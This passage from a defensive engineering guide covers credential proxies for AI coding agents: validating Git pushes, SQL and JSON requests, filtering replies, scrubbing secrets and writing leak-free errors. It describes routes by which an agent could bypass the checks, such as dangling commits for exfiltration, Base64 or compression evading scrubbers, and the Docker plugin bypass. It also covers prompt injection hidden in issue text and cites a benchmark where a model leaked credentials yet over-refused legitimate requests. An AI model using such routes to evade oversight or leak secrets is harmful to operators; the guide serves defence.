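Repeated field names are a separate problem. The JSON standard advises against them but doesn't forbid them, so a request can contain `{"amount": 500, "amount": 500000}`. Many parsers keep the last value, and some keep the first. If the proxy's parser keeps 500 and the payments company's parser keeps 500,000, the proxy approves a refund of 5 euros and the customer receives 5,000. Schema validation can't catch this because it runs after parsing, when only one value is left.

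The proxy should use a parser that rejects repeated names, then write a new body from the checked values, as it does with URLs. It should also set the `Content-Type` header itself, because an upstream that accepts both JSON and web-form data could interpret the same bytes differently.

Some request formats, such as GitHub's GraphQL interface, are too flexible for a short schema. According to Anthropic, the GitHub proxy for Claude Code's cloud sessions rejects all GraphQL requests and returns an error message that gives the older REST API as the alternative. In REST requests, the path identifies the repository, and the proxy serves only repositories attached to the session. Rejecting GraphQL breaks `gh pr` and `gh issue`, along with anything that exists only in GraphQL, such as GitHub's newer project boards.

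### Git pushes

A push has two parts. The Git client first sends a list of the references, or refs, that it wants to change. It then sends a packfile, a compressed file that holds the new commits and their contents. Git's protocol manual specifies one line per reference, with the commit it points to now, the commit it should point to, and its name. With the commit identifiers shortened, a push to the agent's branch looks like this:

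```
74730d41 5a3f6be7 refs/heads/agent-work
```

An identifier of all zeros means there is no commit. Zeros in the first position create the reference, and zeros in the second delete it.

The proxy should check this list before it forwards anything:

1. Read the lines in order. Each line starts with its own length, and a marker ends the list.
2. Refuse the push unless the list has exactly one line.
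3. Compare the full name with `refs/heads/agent-work`. A tag with the same short name would be `refs/tags/agent-work`.
4. Refuse zeros in either position. The operator creates the branch in advance, so the agent never has to create or delete one.
5. Refuse the push unless the new commit descends from the old one.
6. Refuse push certificates and push options. A certificate is a signed push that carries its own list of changes in place of the ordinary one. Options are extra text for the server, which may act on it. GitLab, for example, can open a merge request in response to an option.

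The fifth check prevents forced updates, which replace a branch's history and can drop a colleague's commits from it. Nothing in the list marks an update as forced, so the proxy needs the repository's history to compare the old and new commits. Git's own client normally refuses to send a forced update, but an agent behind an HTTP proxy controls the client and can override this. If the proxy has no copy of the history, the operator can have GitHub block forced pushes instead. A broker that runs its own Git without the `--force` option already has this protection.

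The old commit in the list also prevents a change between the check and the update. Before the server moves the branch, it confirms that the branch still points to that commit.

GitProxy, an open-source program that stands between developers and a Git server, holds each push until someone approves it. OSV's *GitProxy Approval Bypass When Pushing Multiple Branches* (2025) describes a parser that checked only the first branch in a push, so any unapproved branches pushed together with an approved one also reached the server. According to the record, a well-meaning user was much more likely to trigger this by accident. Version 1.19.2 refuses any push that doesn't update exactly one reference.

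GitProxy had other flaws in the same versions. Miggo's *CVE-2025-54584* explains that the proxy found the packfile by searching for the last occurrence of "PACK", which can also appear in a committed file. Reading the push in order avoids this mistake. OSV's *CVE-2025-54585* (2025) records that creating a new branch could bypass the approval of earlier commits on its parent branch.

The fourth flaw, described in OSV's *CVE-2025-54586*, let a user add commits to the packfile that no branch pointed to. These commits didn't appear in the repository's visible history, but GitHub still served them to anyone with their direct address. An agent could use them to pass data to an outsider while the reference list looked normal. The broker with its own copy of `acme/shop` avoids this because its Git builds a new packfile containing only what the branch needs.

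### Anthropic's Git proxy

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* still described the Git proxy for Claude Code on the web as it worked at launch, when it allowed `git push` only to the session's current working branch. By November, the documentation had changed. The proxy now rejects deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch, but it "doesn't limit which branches a push can update". Anthropic tells users to restrict branches with GitHub's protection rules.

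A rule on GitHub applies to every client, including one that bypasses the proxy, and GitHub has the history needed to recognise a forced update. But the rule does nothing until somebody sets it up, and a user who relied on the earlier description may have left `main` unprotected. In the example, the operator should use both the rule and the proxy's check, since the check is a single comparison.

A push to a permitted branch can still contain a harmful file. GitHub can run the workflow files in a newly pushed branch, and those workflows may have access to the repository's secrets. The proxy can refuse changes under `.github/workflows`. The operator can also use a token that lacks permission to change workflows, so that GitHub refuses those changes.

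Scanning helps with other files. GitHub scans its Copilot cloud agent's work for security flaws, new dependencies with known problems, and keys and tokens. These scans look for recognisable patterns, so they would probably miss a customer's address in a code comment.

### SQL queries

Suppose the agent also needs to look up orders in the shop's PostgreSQL database, and the operator installs an MCP server with a tool that runs queries in SQL, the standard database language. Queries that read data usually begin with `SELECT`, so an obvious way to make the tool read-only is to test for that word. Theory Delta's *Every MCP database server enforces read-only with a string check* (2026) reproduces this test from a server by ExecuteAutomation.

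Checking that a query string begins with `SELECT` does not ensure that it only reads data. The string can contain several statements, separated by semicolons, and the check covers only the first. Even a single `SELECT` can call functions that do more than read tables. Node.js Security gives the example of a function that ends other users' connections. The check also rejects some legitimate queries, such as those that begin with `WITH`.

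Theory Delta's title overstates the case, because Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL used a stronger mechanism. The server ran the agent's query inside a read-only transaction, where PostgreSQL refuses all writes, and then rolled the transaction back. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains how this still failed. The server's database library accepted several statements in one string, so a query could end the transaction early and then write to the database. In Datadog's demonstration, one tool call deleted every table.

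The server didn't check that the string held only one statement. The fix sends the query as a prepared statement, which PostgreSQL limits to one statement. It also closes the connection after each call. The original server reused connections, so one caller could set a one-millisecond time limit and make other people's queries fail.

A researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's first release. Anthropic fixed the source code on 29 May 2025 and archived the project the same day, without publishing the fix as a package. The vulnerable package still had 21,000 downloads a week in August. Datadog recommends a patched version by Zed Industries for anyone who can't switch to another server.

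Better parsing makes checks on a request's contents harder to bypass, but not impossible. Forkast reports a way to bypass the checks in Postgres MCP Pro and argues that such checks are no substitute for limits in the database itself. PointGuard AI's *Three Database MCP Servers Break in Three Different Ways (CVE-2025-66335)* describes an MCP server for Apache Doris that checked only the first part of each query.

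A read-only role is stronger. A role is a database account with its own permissions, and the operator can create one that reads three columns of one table:

```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (id, charge_id, status) ON orders TO agent_reader;
```

PostgreSQL checks these permissions on every statement it runs, so the check doesn't depend on a second parser that might interpret the statement differently. AWS (2026) calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges the strongest control for its own PostgreSQL server. For example, a flaw in that server let a statement that starts a program on the database machine get past read-only mode, but AWS lists installations as affected only if their role was an administrator or had explicit permission to run programs.

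The role does not prevent slow queries or changes to a shared connection's settings. PostgreSQL also lets every role call most functions by default, including functions that run with their owner's permissions. The operator should therefore keep the single-statement rule and the fresh connection, and withdraw access to functions the agent doesn't need.

If the agent only looks up the order for a charge, a fixed query that accepts a charge identifier is even safer. Microsoft (2026) offers a compromise in its SQL MCP Server, which exposes only the tables, views and stored procedures that the operator lists and can hide fields from particular roles. Datadog acknowledges that agents often need more open-ended tools than a fixed query.

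### Content the proxy cannot read in full

All these checks assume that the checker receives the same content as the upstream. That assumption failed twice in Docker Engine, the program that runs Docker's containers. Its API normally gives a user full access or none. For finer control, an operator can install an authorization plugin, which approves or denies each request. The request that creates a container always uses the same path, and its body determines whether the container is isolated or can read the host's entire disk.

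In both flaws, Docker Engine sent the plugin a request without its body, then carried out the complete request if the plugin approved. The first, CVE-2024-41110, affected requests that declared a body length of zero. Docker fixed it in January 2019 but left the fix out of later versions, and patched it again in July 2024.

OSV's *Moby has AuthZ plugin bypass when provided oversized request bodies* (2026) attributes the second flaw, CVE-2026-34040, to an incomplete fix of the first. Moby is the open-source project behind Docker Engine. Request bodies larger than 1 MB never reached the authorization plugin (The Hacker News, 2026). Docker Engine 29.3.1 fixed this in March 2026.

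Vladimir Tokarev of the security company Cyera, one of several people who found the second flaw, said that it worked against every plugin. Docker's account of the first flaw suggests an exception, because a plugin that denies by default could refuse a creation request with no body. Cyera also warned that if a plugin refused a request during ordinary debugging, an agent might find the bypass without any injected instructions. OSV rates the likelihood of exploitation as low.

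Docker Engine should have refused any request whose body it could not pass on in full. The same rule applies to a proxy:

- Count the bytes as they arrive, whatever length the request declares, and refuse the request once it exceeds the limit. The proxy must never check the first part and forward the rest.
- Hold the whole body until the check is finished.
- Refuse compressed bodies, or limit their size after decompression, because a small file can expand to gigabytes.
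- Refuse any content type for which the proxy has no parser.

A limit of 4 KB is ample for a refund request. Packfiles are harder to limit because they can be large. A proxy that checks only the reference list can forward the packfile as it arrives, but it can't enforce rules about files or hidden commits. To enforce those rules, the proxy has to store the whole packfile first and refuse pushes above, say, 100 MB. An agent can often split a larger push into several smaller ones.

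### Misuse of valid access

An agent can misuse the payments key without stealing it, because the proxy adds the key to every request that passes the checks. Hiding credentials can therefore seem to miss the larger danger. The proxy in ZenML's tutorial doesn't solve this problem, but the tutorial's next stage replaces raw web requests with typed services, which are calls of a fixed form that run outside the sandbox.

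A comment can be a permitted request with valid text and still have large effects. Anthropic warns that Claude's replies on pull requests can trigger other automation, because some repositories deploy infrastructure in response to a comment. The deployment may use credentials that the agent's proxy never handles. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code can still contact Anthropic's API when the user has disabled network access, so data may leave the sandbox through that connection.

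Supabase, a hosted database service, has an MCP server that can be made read-only. This removes one way of passing data to an attacker, but the programmer Willison (2025) still considers the risk from prompt injection enormous.

The proxy should keep the key from the agent, even though hiding it is not enough. Unlike someone with a stolen key, an agent that misuses the proxy is limited to the permitted operations and loses its access when the operator turns the proxy off. The content checks also depend on hiding the key, because an agent that had it could bypass them by sending refund requests straight to the payments company.

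Validation can establish the form of a request, its target and its amount, but not its purpose:

| Question about a refund | Can the proxy answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is the charge identifier well formed? | Yes, from the schema |
| Is the amount 50 euros or less? | Yes, from the schema |
| Does the charge belong to this shop? | Yes, by looking it up |
| Did the shop charge the customer twice? | Partly, by looking for a second identical charge |
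| Is the agent following the operator's instructions or a stranger's? | No, because the request is the same either way |

A narrower operation makes the last question less important. The operator could replace the general refund request with `refund_duplicate`, which accepts only a charge identifier. The proxy would find the matching second charge and refund that amount. Injected instructions could then trigger little more than refunds that customers are owed, although the proxy would occasionally refund a customer who meant to buy the same thing twice.

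A limited credential is a second safeguard here, as it is for administrative paths. The payments key should be able to issue refunds but not change the shop's bank account.

A person can consider a request's purpose, but only if they read what they approve, so approval prompts should be rare. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use. The operator should require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as large refunds or merges into `main`. The prompt should show the exact values the proxy will send, rather than rely on the agent's summary, which injected text may have influenced. Each approval should cover only that request, so a different charge or amount needs a new approval.

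## Returning only the data the agent asked for

When a request passes every check, the proxy carries it out and the upstream replies. To the upstream, the proxy looks like any other client with a valid token, so the reply may include a session cookie or the token's permissions. These are meant for the credential's holder, and the agent should not receive them.

The proxy should return only the result of the permitted operation, without anything that grants further access or exposes the proxy's own state. If the agent reads an issue, the proxy should return the issue's text and a few facts about it, such as its number and date.

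### What else a reply can contain

| Item | Where it appears | What the agent gains |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | `Set-Cookie` header | A signed-in session that works without the credential |
| Newly issued token | Body | Direct access until the token expires |
| Signed download link | Body or `Location` header | A file that anyone with the link can fetch |
| Redirect address | `Location` header | Names of internal machines, sometimes with a token in the URL |
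| Echoed request headers | Debugging endpoints and some error pages | The credential that the proxy added |
| Debug fields | Headers or body | Software versions, database queries, internal addresses |

The proxy removes cookies from the agent's requests, so the agent cannot use a stolen session through the proxy. But a session cookie often works from any machine, and the agent could pass it to an outsider in a commit.

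When the proxy uses one common type of token, GitHub's replies include an `X-OAuth-Scopes` header that lists the token's permissions. An agent looking for flaws in the proxy can learn from this header which operations would succeed if it got past the proxy's checks.

The response body can contain more than the agent asked for. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issues* shows a sample reply to a request for all issues assigned to the token's owner. The reply contains one issue, whose text is a single sentence, and the full record of the issue's repository. That record includes dozens of URLs, the caller's permissions and a field called `temp_clone_token`, whose name suggests a temporary credential for cloning the repository. A request for one repository's issues may return less, but an operator who relied on that would have to keep checking that it still did.

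Some services expect a client to exchange a long-lived secret for a short-lived token. Varlock's *Proxy routing rules* gives a rule for this exchange that has the proxy insert the real secret into one field of the request. The reply contains a new access token. Varlock scrubs from replies the values that a rule sent to that host, but this token wasn't among them, so the agent would apparently receive a working credential. It is safer for the proxy to make the exchange itself, keep the token and give the agent a placeholder. Similarly, the proxy can fetch the file behind a signed download link and return its contents instead of the link.

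### Three designs

Passing the reply through unchanged is the simplest design, and it works with every client and format. In ZenML's tutorial, the agent's container reads the wiki's reply directly. The agent never sees the token, but only because the wiki does not repeat it. Infisical's *Security & Architecture* explains in detail how its proxy authenticates agents and adds credentials to requests, but does not mention filtering replies. E2B, a company that runs sandboxes for agents, tells users to choose trusted hosts because those hosts receive the credential. Passing replies through is reasonable if the operator also wrote the upstream service and knows everything it returns.

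Scrubbing the reply for known secrets can catch an echoed credential, but the proxy cannot search for a cookie or download link it has never seen. Searching for typical formats helps a little. GitHub says its automation service removes from its logs anything that looks like a database connection string or one of several kinds of token, even if nobody registered it as a secret. The clone token in GitHub's sample reply has none of those tokens' prefixes, so a search for them would miss it.

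In the third design, the proxy builds a new reply from the permitted fields and headers in the upstream's reply and discards everything else. The proxy drops cookies and tokens because they aren't on the list of permitted items, so nobody has to recognise them as dangerous.

| | Pass through | Scrub | Build a new reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echoed credential | Reaches the agent | Reaches the agent only in a form the search misses | Reaches the agent only inside a permitted field |
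| New cookies, tokens and links | Reach the agent | Mostly reach the agent | Reach the agent only inside a permitted field |
| Field that the upstream adds later | Reaches the agent | Reaches the agent | Stays out until the operator permits it |
| Existing client programs | Work | Usually work | May need changes |
| Work for the operator | None | A setting for each credential | A field list for each operation |

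### Building the issue list

Suppose the operator lets the agent list the open issues in `acme/shop` so that it can find bugs to fix. The proxy handles the operation as follows:

1. Write the request to GitHub. The agent supplies only a page number. The proxy sets every other parameter and header, and asks for an uncompressed reply.
2. Check that the reply has status 200 and contains JSON. In any other case, send the agent an error message that the proxy wrote itself.
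3. Read the body up to a limit, such as 5 MB, and stop with an error if there is more.
4. Parse the body and require a list.
5. Skip every entry that has a `pull_request` field. GitHub treats pull requests as issues and may return both.
6. Copy the permitted fields of each remaining entry into a new object and check their types.
7. Search the copied text for known secrets, then shorten any text that is too long.
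8. Write a new body and new headers.

In Python, steps 6 and 7 could look like this:

```python
def issue_for_agent(entry):
    return {
        "number": whole_number(entry["number"]),
        "title": clean_text(entry["title"], 300),
        "body": clean_text(entry["body"] or "", 20000),
        "labels": [clean_text(x["name"], 50) for x in entry["labels"]],
        "author_role": one_of(entry["author_association"], ROLES),
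        "updated_at": timestamp(entry["updated_at"]),
    }
```

Each helper function raises an error if the value has the wrong type, and `clean_text` also scrubs and shortens the text. The agent receives a reply like this:

```json
{
  "issues": [
    {
      "number": 271,
      "title": "Charged twice for one order",
      "body": "My card shows two payments for order 5512.",
      "labels": ["payments"],
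      "author_role": "NONE",
      "updated_at": "2026-11-24T09:12:40Z"
    }
  ],
  "next_page": 2
}
```

The proxy sends two headers with it, `Content-Type` and `Content-Length`, and writes both itself. GitHub puts the address of the next page in a `Link` header, which the proxy reduces to a number. The agent needs that number because step 5 can leave a page almost empty even when more issues follow.

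Step 1 sets the `Accept` header because its value determines whether GitHub returns the issue's text in `body`, `body_text`, `body_html` or all three. A proxy that only removed unwanted fields would need to know about every variant. If the proxy instead returns only the fields on a permitted list, an unexpected format can only cause the text to be missing.

The field list has to change whenever the agent needs a new field, and programs such as `gh` expect GitHub's own format. For those programs, the operator can keep GitHub's field names and nesting but omit unwanted fields, which many clients tolerate. This compatibility problem doesn't arise for an MCP tool such as `read_issue`, whose author defines the format, or for a broker's fixed operations. After a push, for example, `push_work` can return the new commit's identifier instead of Git's output, which may include messages from the server.

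A list of fields does not restrict what a permitted field contains. If a colleague pasted a token into an issue, or a proxy once replaced a placeholder in a comment with a token, the token arrives as ordinary text. Step 7 is for such cases, so the third design still needs a scrubber.

### How scrubbing misses a secret

The tool described in fnox's *Credential proxy* replaces any secret it finds in a reply with the placeholder the agent sent.

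Varlock documents the limits of its own scrubber unusually clearly:

- It finds only exact copies of a secret.
- It searches only small, uncompressed text bodies, and passes bodies over 2 MB through without a search.
- The agent's program controls compression through its own `Accept-Encoding` header.
- It looks only for the secrets that a matching rule sends to that host. If someone pasted the GitHub token into the description of a payment, the scrubber would not look for it in a reply from the payments API.

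Basic authentication, an old method that many services still accept, shows why exact matching is weak. The client joins a user name and password with a colon and converts the result to Base64, an encoding that turns every three bytes into four characters. For `user:pass`, the conversion works like this:

| Original | `use` | `r:p` | `ass` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | `dXNl` | `cjpw` | `YXNz` |

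The request header therefore contains `dXNlcjpwYXNz`, the Base64 form of `user:pass`. If a debugging page echoes the header, a search for `pass` or `user:pass` finds nothing, although anyone can decode the string. Searching for `cGFzcw==`, the Base64 form of `pass` alone, also fails. Base64 encodes three characters at a time, and the groups start at a different letter of the password when `user:` comes before it.

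Varlock has a separate option for this method. The proxy writes the header itself, so it knows the encoded value and searches replies for that too. *Security*, Permit.io's documentation for its agent proxy, describes a broader search that covers headers as well as bodies. It looks for the secret in two variants of Base64, in lower-case hexadecimal and, if the credential was part of the URL's query, in percent-encoding. The search still misses a secret if the upstream changes the case of its letters or writes them as JSON escapes, such as `\u0070` for `p`.

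Services that remove secrets from logs have the same problem. GitHub says its redaction "is not guaranteed", because a secret can change form in many ways. CloudBees' *Mask ephemeral secrets in Pipeline build logs* adds that a shell may escape special characters when it prints a secret, so the output no longer matches the stored secret.

GitHub's *Unmasked Secret Exposure* warns that if someone stores a JSON object as one secret, GitHub does not mask the individual values that a program reads from it. A proxy that loads a credential file should therefore add each secret value in the file to its search list.

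Scrubbing can reveal a short secret. If the password is `pass`, the scrubber turns `passenger` into `[removed]enger`, and a reader can guess the missing letters. Long random credentials avoid this because they do not occur in ordinary text.

### Which limits a better scrubber can remove

| Limit | What the proxy can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The agent asks for compression | Replace the agent's `Accept-Encoding` header | Upstreams that compress anyway |
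| The reply is compressed | Decompress it before the search and refuse unknown formats | Compressed files inside the reply |
| The body is large | Search it in pieces or refuse it | Some legitimate replies fail |
| The reply contains JSON escapes | Parse the reply and search the decoded text | Text that the upstream escaped twice |
| The secret is in a common encoding | Search for each encoded form | Encodings that nobody listed |
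| The copy is incomplete or altered | Very little | Nearly all such copies |
| The proxy has never seen the secret | Search for known token formats | Tokens without a recognisable format |

Compression is the easiest of these to fix. In an old bug report for nginx, a web server often used as a proxy, a user complained that text replacement stopped working when the client asked for a compressed reply. The user got it working again by having nginx clear the client's `Accept-Encoding` header. A developer closed the report because nginx cannot replace text in a reply that the upstream server has already compressed.

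Other proxies decompress the reply. Proxelar's *proxyapi 0.4.7*, a library for proxies that inspect traffic, decodes three common compression formats before it runs an operator's script on a body, then recompresses the result. It passes any other format through untouched. A scrubber built this way should refuse formats it can't decode, or the agent could bypass it by requesting one.

Permit.io is stricter and withholds any compressed reply while scrubbing is on. It also withholds any reply that isn't chunked, meaning sent piece by piece without a declared total length. Many ordinary replies declare a length, so this rule could block a lot of harmless traffic. An operator can stop the blocking by turning scrubbing off for a credential, but the agent then receives any secret echoed in a reply. Permit.io advises against this. Step 1 of the issue list requests an uncompressed reply, which avoids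 the compression problem when the upstream complies.

Better engineering can't solve the problem of altered copies, because an upstream can shorten, reorder or re-encode text in endless ways, and the agent often influences how, for example by choosing an output format. Varlock therefore calls scrubbing "defense-in-depth, not a boundary", since a boundary would have to withstand an agent that tries one variation after another. Scrubbing is still worth having because it catches accidents, such as an error page that prints the request's headers.

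Ideally, the upstream never receives the secret. Some services accept a signature that the client computes from the request and the secret. Varlock can compute such signatures in the proxy, including the kind that Amazon's cloud services use, so the secret stays there and the upstream cannot echo it. The operator in the example cannot use this method because GitHub and the payments company expect the credential itself. For these services, the exact path rules offer more protection than scrubbing, since the agent cannot reach a debugging endpoint that is not on the list.

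### Instructions in the returned text

The new issue list contains no credentials, but strangers wrote some of its text and can put instructions for the agent in a title or body. GitHub tells people who write workflows to treat fields such as `body` as potentially untrusted, because the text can end up in a script and run as code. An agent can follow an injected instruction just by reading it, even if the text never runs as code.

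In July 2026, Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reported on research in which injected text led agent pipelines to publish command output containing secrets.

A fixed structure offers some protection because the proxy's JSON encoder escapes quotation marks and line breaks, so an attacker cannot use an issue's text to close its field and add a false `author_role`. The proxy can also label the text, for instance by naming the field `untrusted_body` or stating in the tool's description that strangers may have written it. Such labels may make a model less likely to follow instructions in the text.

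Neither measure makes the text safe. When a database receives a value through a prepared statement, it never treats the value as a command. A language model has no such separation. It reads the label and the issue as one sequence of text, so a persuasive issue can outweigh the label. A filter for suspicious phrases, like any list of forbidden things, misses whatever isn't on the list, and there are more ways to phrase an instruction than to spell an option.

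The proxy can at least make sure people and the agent read the same text. GitHub does not display HTML comments, but the raw form of an issue includes them, so they can hold instructions that no colleague would notice. The proxy can remove these comments, along with invisible characters. It can also use `author_role` to hold back issues from people with no connection to the project until someone has read them, though that would be a poor rule for an online shop, whose most useful bug reports come from customers.

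Most of the protection therefore has to come from limiting what the agent can do after it reads the text. Anthropic points out that an agent can send data to any domain on the proxy's allowlist. The field list also limits the harm if an injected instruction makes the agent copy a charge into a commit. If the charge lookup returns the amount, date and status but not the customer's name or address, the agent can leak much less.

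### Streaming, binary content and length limits

Some upstreams send a reply in pieces over several minutes, and the agent may need the first piece before the last one exists. A scrubber that searches each piece separately misses a secret that starts in one piece and ends in the next. To prevent this, the proxy holds back the end of each piece until the next one arrives. If the longest string on its search list is 40 bytes long, it holds back the last 39 bytes.

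The proxy cannot take back what it has already released, so it cannot check a streamed reply as a whole. If the stream consists of separate messages, the proxy can wait for each complete message, build a new one from the permitted fields and release that. It should also discard trailers, which are headers that follow the body, unless the operator has listed them.

On hosts that have a rule, Varlock does not support WebSockets (two-way connections that stay open) or gRPC (a protocol for calls between programs). This is inconvenient, but it means such traffic fails rather than reaching the agent unsearched.

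To remove fields from a binary message, a proxy needs a parser for that format. Envoy's *Proto API Scrubber* filter does this for gRPC. The operator supplies a description of the message format, and the filter collects the stream, decodes it and removes the fields that the operator restricted. It keeps all other fields, so a new field reaches the agent by default. In fields that hold key-value pairs, the filter can remove the values but keeps the keys, so the operator should check that no key is sensitive.

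Searching an image, a PDF or an archive for a secret achieves little, because these formats often compress their contents. The proxy should refuse file types that the agent does not need. If the agent needs a PDF, a converter in a separate sandbox can extract the text, which the proxy can then treat like any other text. Git's packfiles are also compressed, so the broker limits what the agent receives by choosing which refs to put into the bundle. If someone once committed a password to a permitted branch, the agent will receive it, and the owner has to replace it.

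Every reply needs a maximum length, if only because a very long one can fill the proxy's memory and the model's context window. Varlock passes a body over 2 MB through unsearched, while fnox limits every reply to 10 MiB. A fixed limit is safer because an agent that can request a longer list or a larger page could use it to avoid Varlock's search.

The proxy should shorten individual fields rather than truncate the whole reply, which would leave invalid JSON. It should also mark each shortened field, because the agent may otherwise treat the text as complete and draw the wrong conclusion from it. The proxy has to search for secrets before it shortens anything, as in step 7. Otherwise, the cut can fall in the middle of a token, and the search will not match the part that remains.

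## Writing errors and logs that contain no secrets

When a request fails, many programs return whatever error text the failure produced. In a proxy, that text often comes from code that was just handling the credential. The agent reads the error, and another copy usually goes into a log.

### How a secret gets into an error

| Where the failure occurs | What the error text can contain |
|---|---|
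| Reading a configured address | A URL with a password or token in it |
| The HTTP library | The headers of the outgoing request |
| Starting a command | The whole command, with every argument |
| The command's error stream | Addresses, settings and debugging output |
| The upstream | An error page that repeats the request |
| The proxy's own code | A stack trace, which lists the functions that were running, their files and the original message |

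An error message exposed a password in mcp-searxng, an MCP server for the search engine SearXNG. The August 2026 advisory appears in *Generation of Error Message Containing Sensitive Information*, a list of such flaws published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre. Operators can put a user name and password in the URL the server uses to reach SearXNG. If that URL had an unsupported scheme, version 1.11.0 included the complete URL in its error message. The agent's client received the password in reply to an ordinary search, and again in a log message sent through MCP. Even when the URL was valid, the server sent it, including the password, to each client that connected.

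The project already had a function that removes the user name and password from a URL, but none of these paths called it. Version 1.12.0 fixes the flaw. The advisory recommends calling the function everywhere and leaving configured values out of errors, so that the message names only the unsupported scheme.

LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to model providers, had a similar flaw in version 1.52.1. When it failed to parse a team's settings, it leaked the keys for Langfuse, a service that stores records of model requests. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-0330* (2025) rates the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 because the keys can give full access to the project where Langfuse stores those requests.

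HTTP libraries often attach the outgoing request to the exception they raise. Lightrun's *Remove API key from headers in error message* reproduces a report from a user of Axios, a popular JavaScript library, who found the `Authorization` header in its errors and began deleting it before logging them. The user reported that the error object contained copies of the header in several places. If a proxy converts such an object to text and returns it, the agent receives the credential that the proxy just added to the request.

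### How often printed text exposes credentials

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, looked for leaks in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. They worked in four steps:

1. On 12 February 2026 they copied the list of 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, a public marketplace, and drew a random sample of 17,022.
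2. They searched the sample for words and key formats connected with credentials, then analysed the matching text and code. This left 3,156 skills.
3. They ran each of these with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake credentials with unique markers. Three runs followed the skill's advertised use, and three added injected instructions to material that the skill read. In 1,427 skills, at least one run looked suspicious.
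4. Three of the researchers reviewed those skills by hand and confirmed leaks in 520, or 3.1 per cent of the sample.

The researchers classed 437 of the 520 skills as negligent and 83 as malicious. The negligent skills had 1,371 issues, of which 1,007 (73.5 per cent) were credentials in console logs, debugging output or API responses. The paper sometimes gives 73.5 per cent as the share of all issues, but 1,007 is 59 per cent of the full 1,708. One skill for Google Workspace printed both of the user's OAuth tokens. On a developer's own machine, such a line appears in a terminal and scrolls away. An agent's software captures it and puts it into the model's context window, where an attacker can use injected instructions to request it.

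The true share among skills may be higher, because the first search discarded every skill without a matching word. Skills run in the agent's environment and hold their own credentials, so these numbers don't measure proxies. But a broker that returns everything a program prints creates the same problem, since that text also enters the agent's context window.

The agent may then pass the credential on. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested models with phishing messages, and every model disclosed some credentials. When the task asked for authentication, disclosure rates ranged from 19.9 to 76.7 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked credentials in 31.2 per cent of such cases. When it worked more autonomously, it leaked them in only 1.8 per cent but wrongly refused 88.3 per cent of legitimate cases. An operator therefore can't rely on the agent to protect a secret that the proxy has exposed.

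### A failed fetch from start to finish

Suppose the author of the broker had put the GitHub token in the repository's address instead of supplying it through `GIT_ASKPASS`. The agent wants pull request 318 but asks for 381, which doesn't exist. Git stops with an error, and the broker, a Python program, returns everything it has:

```
File "/srv/broker/git_ops.py", line 88, in fetch
subprocess.CalledProcessError: Command '['/usr/bin/git', 'fetch',
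'https://x-access-token:EXAMPLE-TOKEN@github.com/acme/shop.git',
'refs/pull/381/head']' returned non-zero exit status 128.
fatal: couldn't find remote ref refs/pull/381/head
```

Git wrote only the last line, which is harmless. Current versions of Git remove user names and passwords from the URLs in most of their error messages. The token comes from Python's exception for a failed command, which includes the whole command.

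| Part of the message | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| `EXAMPLE-TOKEN` | A working token for every repository it covers, usable without the proxy |
| `x-access-token` | The token probably belongs to an installed GitHub app |
| `/srv/broker/git_ops.py` | Where the broker's code is, which helps if another flaw lets the agent read files |
| `refs/pull/381/head` | GitHub has no such pull request |

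Only the last of these helps the agent with its task. The broker should return this instead:

```json
{
  "error": "not_found",
  "message": "Pull request 381 is not available. Check the number.",
  "field": "pull_request",
  "received": 381,
  "retry_unchanged": false,
  "reference": "e-7f3a91c2"
}
```

The agent can see which value was wrong and that repeating the request won't help. The reference is a random identifier that also appears in the broker's log, so the operator can look up the details if the agent reports it.

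To choose the code, the broker has to find out what went wrong. Git's exit status doesn't help much, because Git returns 128 for most serious failures. The broker can first run `git ls-remote --exit-code`, which returns 2 if no ref matches. For other failures, it can set Git's language to English and compare the error text with a few known messages. The broker uses that text only to choose a code and never includes it in the reply.

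The broker's author should also remove the token from the address. Git treats the address as an ordinary setting, so any command that prints it can print the token. In 2024 a user reported to Git's developers that `git remote get-url origin` printed an access token. Nieder (2024), in *Git remote origin leaks user access token*, replied that the behaviour was "well known" and moved the discussion to the public mailing list.

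### Why a new message is safer than a filtered one

The broker could instead scrub the raw message, but scrubbing works less well on errors than on ordinary replies because programs shorten, quote and escape values when they report a failure. The filter also has to cover every path by which text can leave. Jenkins, which builds and tests software, masks credentials in its build logs, but according to a July 2025 advisory in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, one of its plugins did not properly mask credentials inside exception messages. In mcp-searxng the filter worked, but nobody had applied it to the error messages.

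The broker builds each error message only from sentences that the operator wrote in advance and values from the agent's request. It never copies the exception, so the reply stays the same even if an upgraded library starts to include headers in its exceptions. When an unforeseen error occurs, the agent gets a vague message and the operator gets a reference number to look up.

The official Python library for MCP works this way by default. According to Model Context Protocol's *Handling errors*, a tool's author can raise a `ToolError`, whose text goes to the model. An unexpected exception produces only "Error executing tool" and the tool's name, and the details go to the server's log. An author can easily undo this default by catching an exception and copying its text into a `ToolError`. The library also forwards the text of an `MCPError`, which rejects the whole request, to the client unchanged.

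Published examples often make this mistake. The short proxy in Innocent's *How to Secure AI Agent API Credentials* (2026) adds a key to each request and returns `error.message` to the agent if the request fails. RapidDev's *How to fix MCP tool execution errors* includes similar code just before advising readers to log the details and return a clean message. Innocent's proxy uses Axios, whose error message is usually a short sentence about the status code, so returning it is much less dangerous than returning the whole error object. But if a connection fails, the message can contain an internal host name or address. With a different library or a database driver, the same pattern may return a message containing the full URL.

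PolicyLayer's *Credential leak via error messages* recommends returning a fixed error message with an opaque reference. Microsoft's *MCP01*, a guide to preventing exposed tokens in MCP systems, recommends redacting secrets before tool output enters the model's context and treats inspecting replies later as a last resort. The proxy can also scrub its error message before sending it, in case the message includes a value from the request that contains a secret.

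### Codes that help the agent recover

A short list of codes covers most failures:

| Code | Cause | Retry unchanged? | Advice in the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| `invalid_value` | A field doesn't match its pattern | No | Correct the named field |
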